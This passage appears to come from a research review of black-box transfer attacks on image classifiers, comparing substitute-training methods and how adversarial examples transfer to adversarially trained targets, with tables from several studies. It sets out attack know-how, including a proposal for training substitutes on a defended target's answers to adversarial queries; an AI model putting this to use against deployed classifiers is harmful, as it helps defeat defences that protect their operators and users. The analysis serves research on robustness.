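| ViT-B | DenseNet-121 | 50.8 | 87.8 | 94.0 |

After DenseNet-121 learned to match Swin-B's outputs, its adversarial examples fooled Swin-B less often, and their average success rate across the nine other networks fell from 58.6% to 56.9%. Chen and colleagues conclude that matching final outputs is not enough when two networks represent an image differently.

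In their results, matching outputs raised success against the witness for ten of the twelve pairs of different networks, although one of the ten depends on a row of results that the paper prints for two witnesses. The two exceptions both involve DenseNet-121, and in one of them the witness is another convolutional network. The results therefore support only the weaker claim that matching outputs can harm an attack, because a difference in architecture does not reliably predict when it will.

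The full method, Spatial Adversarial Alignment (SAA), keeps the output-matching term and adds two others. One compares the networks' predictions for each region of the image. The other matches their outputs and regional predictions on adversarial examples, much as AST does in substitute training.

An ablation with a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B witness suggests that the adversarial term helps more than the regional term. Average success was 45.8% with output matching, 50.1% after adding the regional term, 58.4% after adding the adversarial term instead, and 63.9% with both. But elsewhere the paper reports the same 45.8%, with identical individual rates, for a ResNet-50 witness. Its main comparison reports 53.5% for output matching with a ViT-B witness. If that is the correct baseline, the regional term lowered success when added alone, and the adversarial term added about 5 points instead of nearly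 13.

### Defended targets

Adversarial training moves T's boundaries away from the images it protects. A substitute S trained by output matching on ordinary images may learn T's outputs for those images without learning how far the boundaries have moved. Its adversarial examples will then cross S's boundary but not T's. This is consistent with Djilani and colleagues' tests, in which one of the strongest transfer attacks almost always failed against a defended target.

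Two further studies examine whether computing the attack on a defended network helps. In both, the attacker's networks are trained independently of T rather than on its answers, so the studies show what kind of S works best but not how to train it. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tests nine attacks on 181 models. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compares adversarially trained and ordinary versions of 36 architectures. The table shows the average error rate (%) of the ImageNet targets under attack. The defended figure for Fenaux and colleagues is the median of three substitutes.

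| Substitute and target | Fenaux and colleagues | Awad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary substitute, ordinary target | 57.43 | 67.12 |
| Defended substitute, ordinary target | 32.38 | 73.42 |
| Ordinary substitute, defended target | 30.04 | 51.91 |
| Defended substitute, defended target | 32.56 | 86.84 |

Both studies find that a defended substitute works better against a defended target, as do Djilani and colleagues. Djilani and colleagues also report results for BASES, which combines several substitutes and adjusts their weights by querying T. Its success rate against the most robust models rose from 1.26% to 12.55% when it used robust substitutes.

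Awad and colleagues found that defended substitutes also worked better against ordinary targets, while Fenaux and colleagues found them much worse, as did Djilani and colleagues. The perturbation bound may explain the difference, since Awad and colleagues allowed changes of 16/255 per pixel and the other two studies allowed 4/255 on ImageNet. Robust networks tend to rely on larger and more visible features, so changes computed on them may need a larger bound to affect an ordinary network. The strength of the adversarial training could also matter. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that light training improved transfer and heavy training reduced it, and Awad and colleagues used a fast variant called free adversarial training.

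Fenaux and colleagues also conclude that the robustness of a defended substitute matters little. They tested ten defended CIFAR-10 models, from the least to the most robust, and found that the correlation between robustness and transfer was between −0.5 and 0.5 for each of the nine attacks. With only ten models, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

Attacks built on even a well-matched substitute fail against most defended models. In Fenaux and colleagues' study, the defended ImageNet targets had an error rate of 28.34% without any attack, and using a defended substitute added only about 4 points on average. On CIFAR-10, the best attack added 17.19 points with a defended substitute and 4.61 with an ordinary one. A perfect copy of the target would help only to the extent that the target is vulnerable to white-box attacks.

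These findings suggest that, in substitute training, a boundary constraint should have an advantage against a defended target, provided that the attacker queries T with adversarial examples. A robust T will usually label such examples correctly. Training S on those labels, as in AST and the second phase of Hosseini and colleagues' procedure, is in effect adversarial training, so S should become more like a defended network. Output matching on ordinary images has no comparable effect. The attacker would not need to know that T has a defence.

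Starting from a network that is already robust might not be enough, because training it on T's answers to ordinary images could erase its robustness. Fenaux and colleagues tested an attack, LGV, that continues to train the substitute at a high learning rate before computing the adversarial examples. With a defended CIFAR-10 substitute, LGV raised the error rate of ordinary targets to 91.89%, while no other attack using the same substitute raised it above 30%. The researchers suspect that the extra training erases the substitute's robustness.

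Some evidence supports parts of this prediction. Djilani and colleagues describe an early black-box study, apparently Papernot and colleagues', that included adversarially trained targets. When the targets had been trained with small perturbations, the attacker could get around the defence by doubling the perturbation size, but training with larger perturbations made the target more robust. Chen and colleagues tested SAA against twelve defences, including adversarially trained Inception networks, and average success rose from 27.3% to 53.0%. They did not test output matching alone, and they combined four differently aligned copies of a ResNet-50, so some of the gain may come from the combination.

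Meng and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Moraffah and Liu compare the two approaches only on ordinary targets. A direct test would train one substitute by output matching and another with a boundary constraint, using the same queries to the same adversarially trained target.
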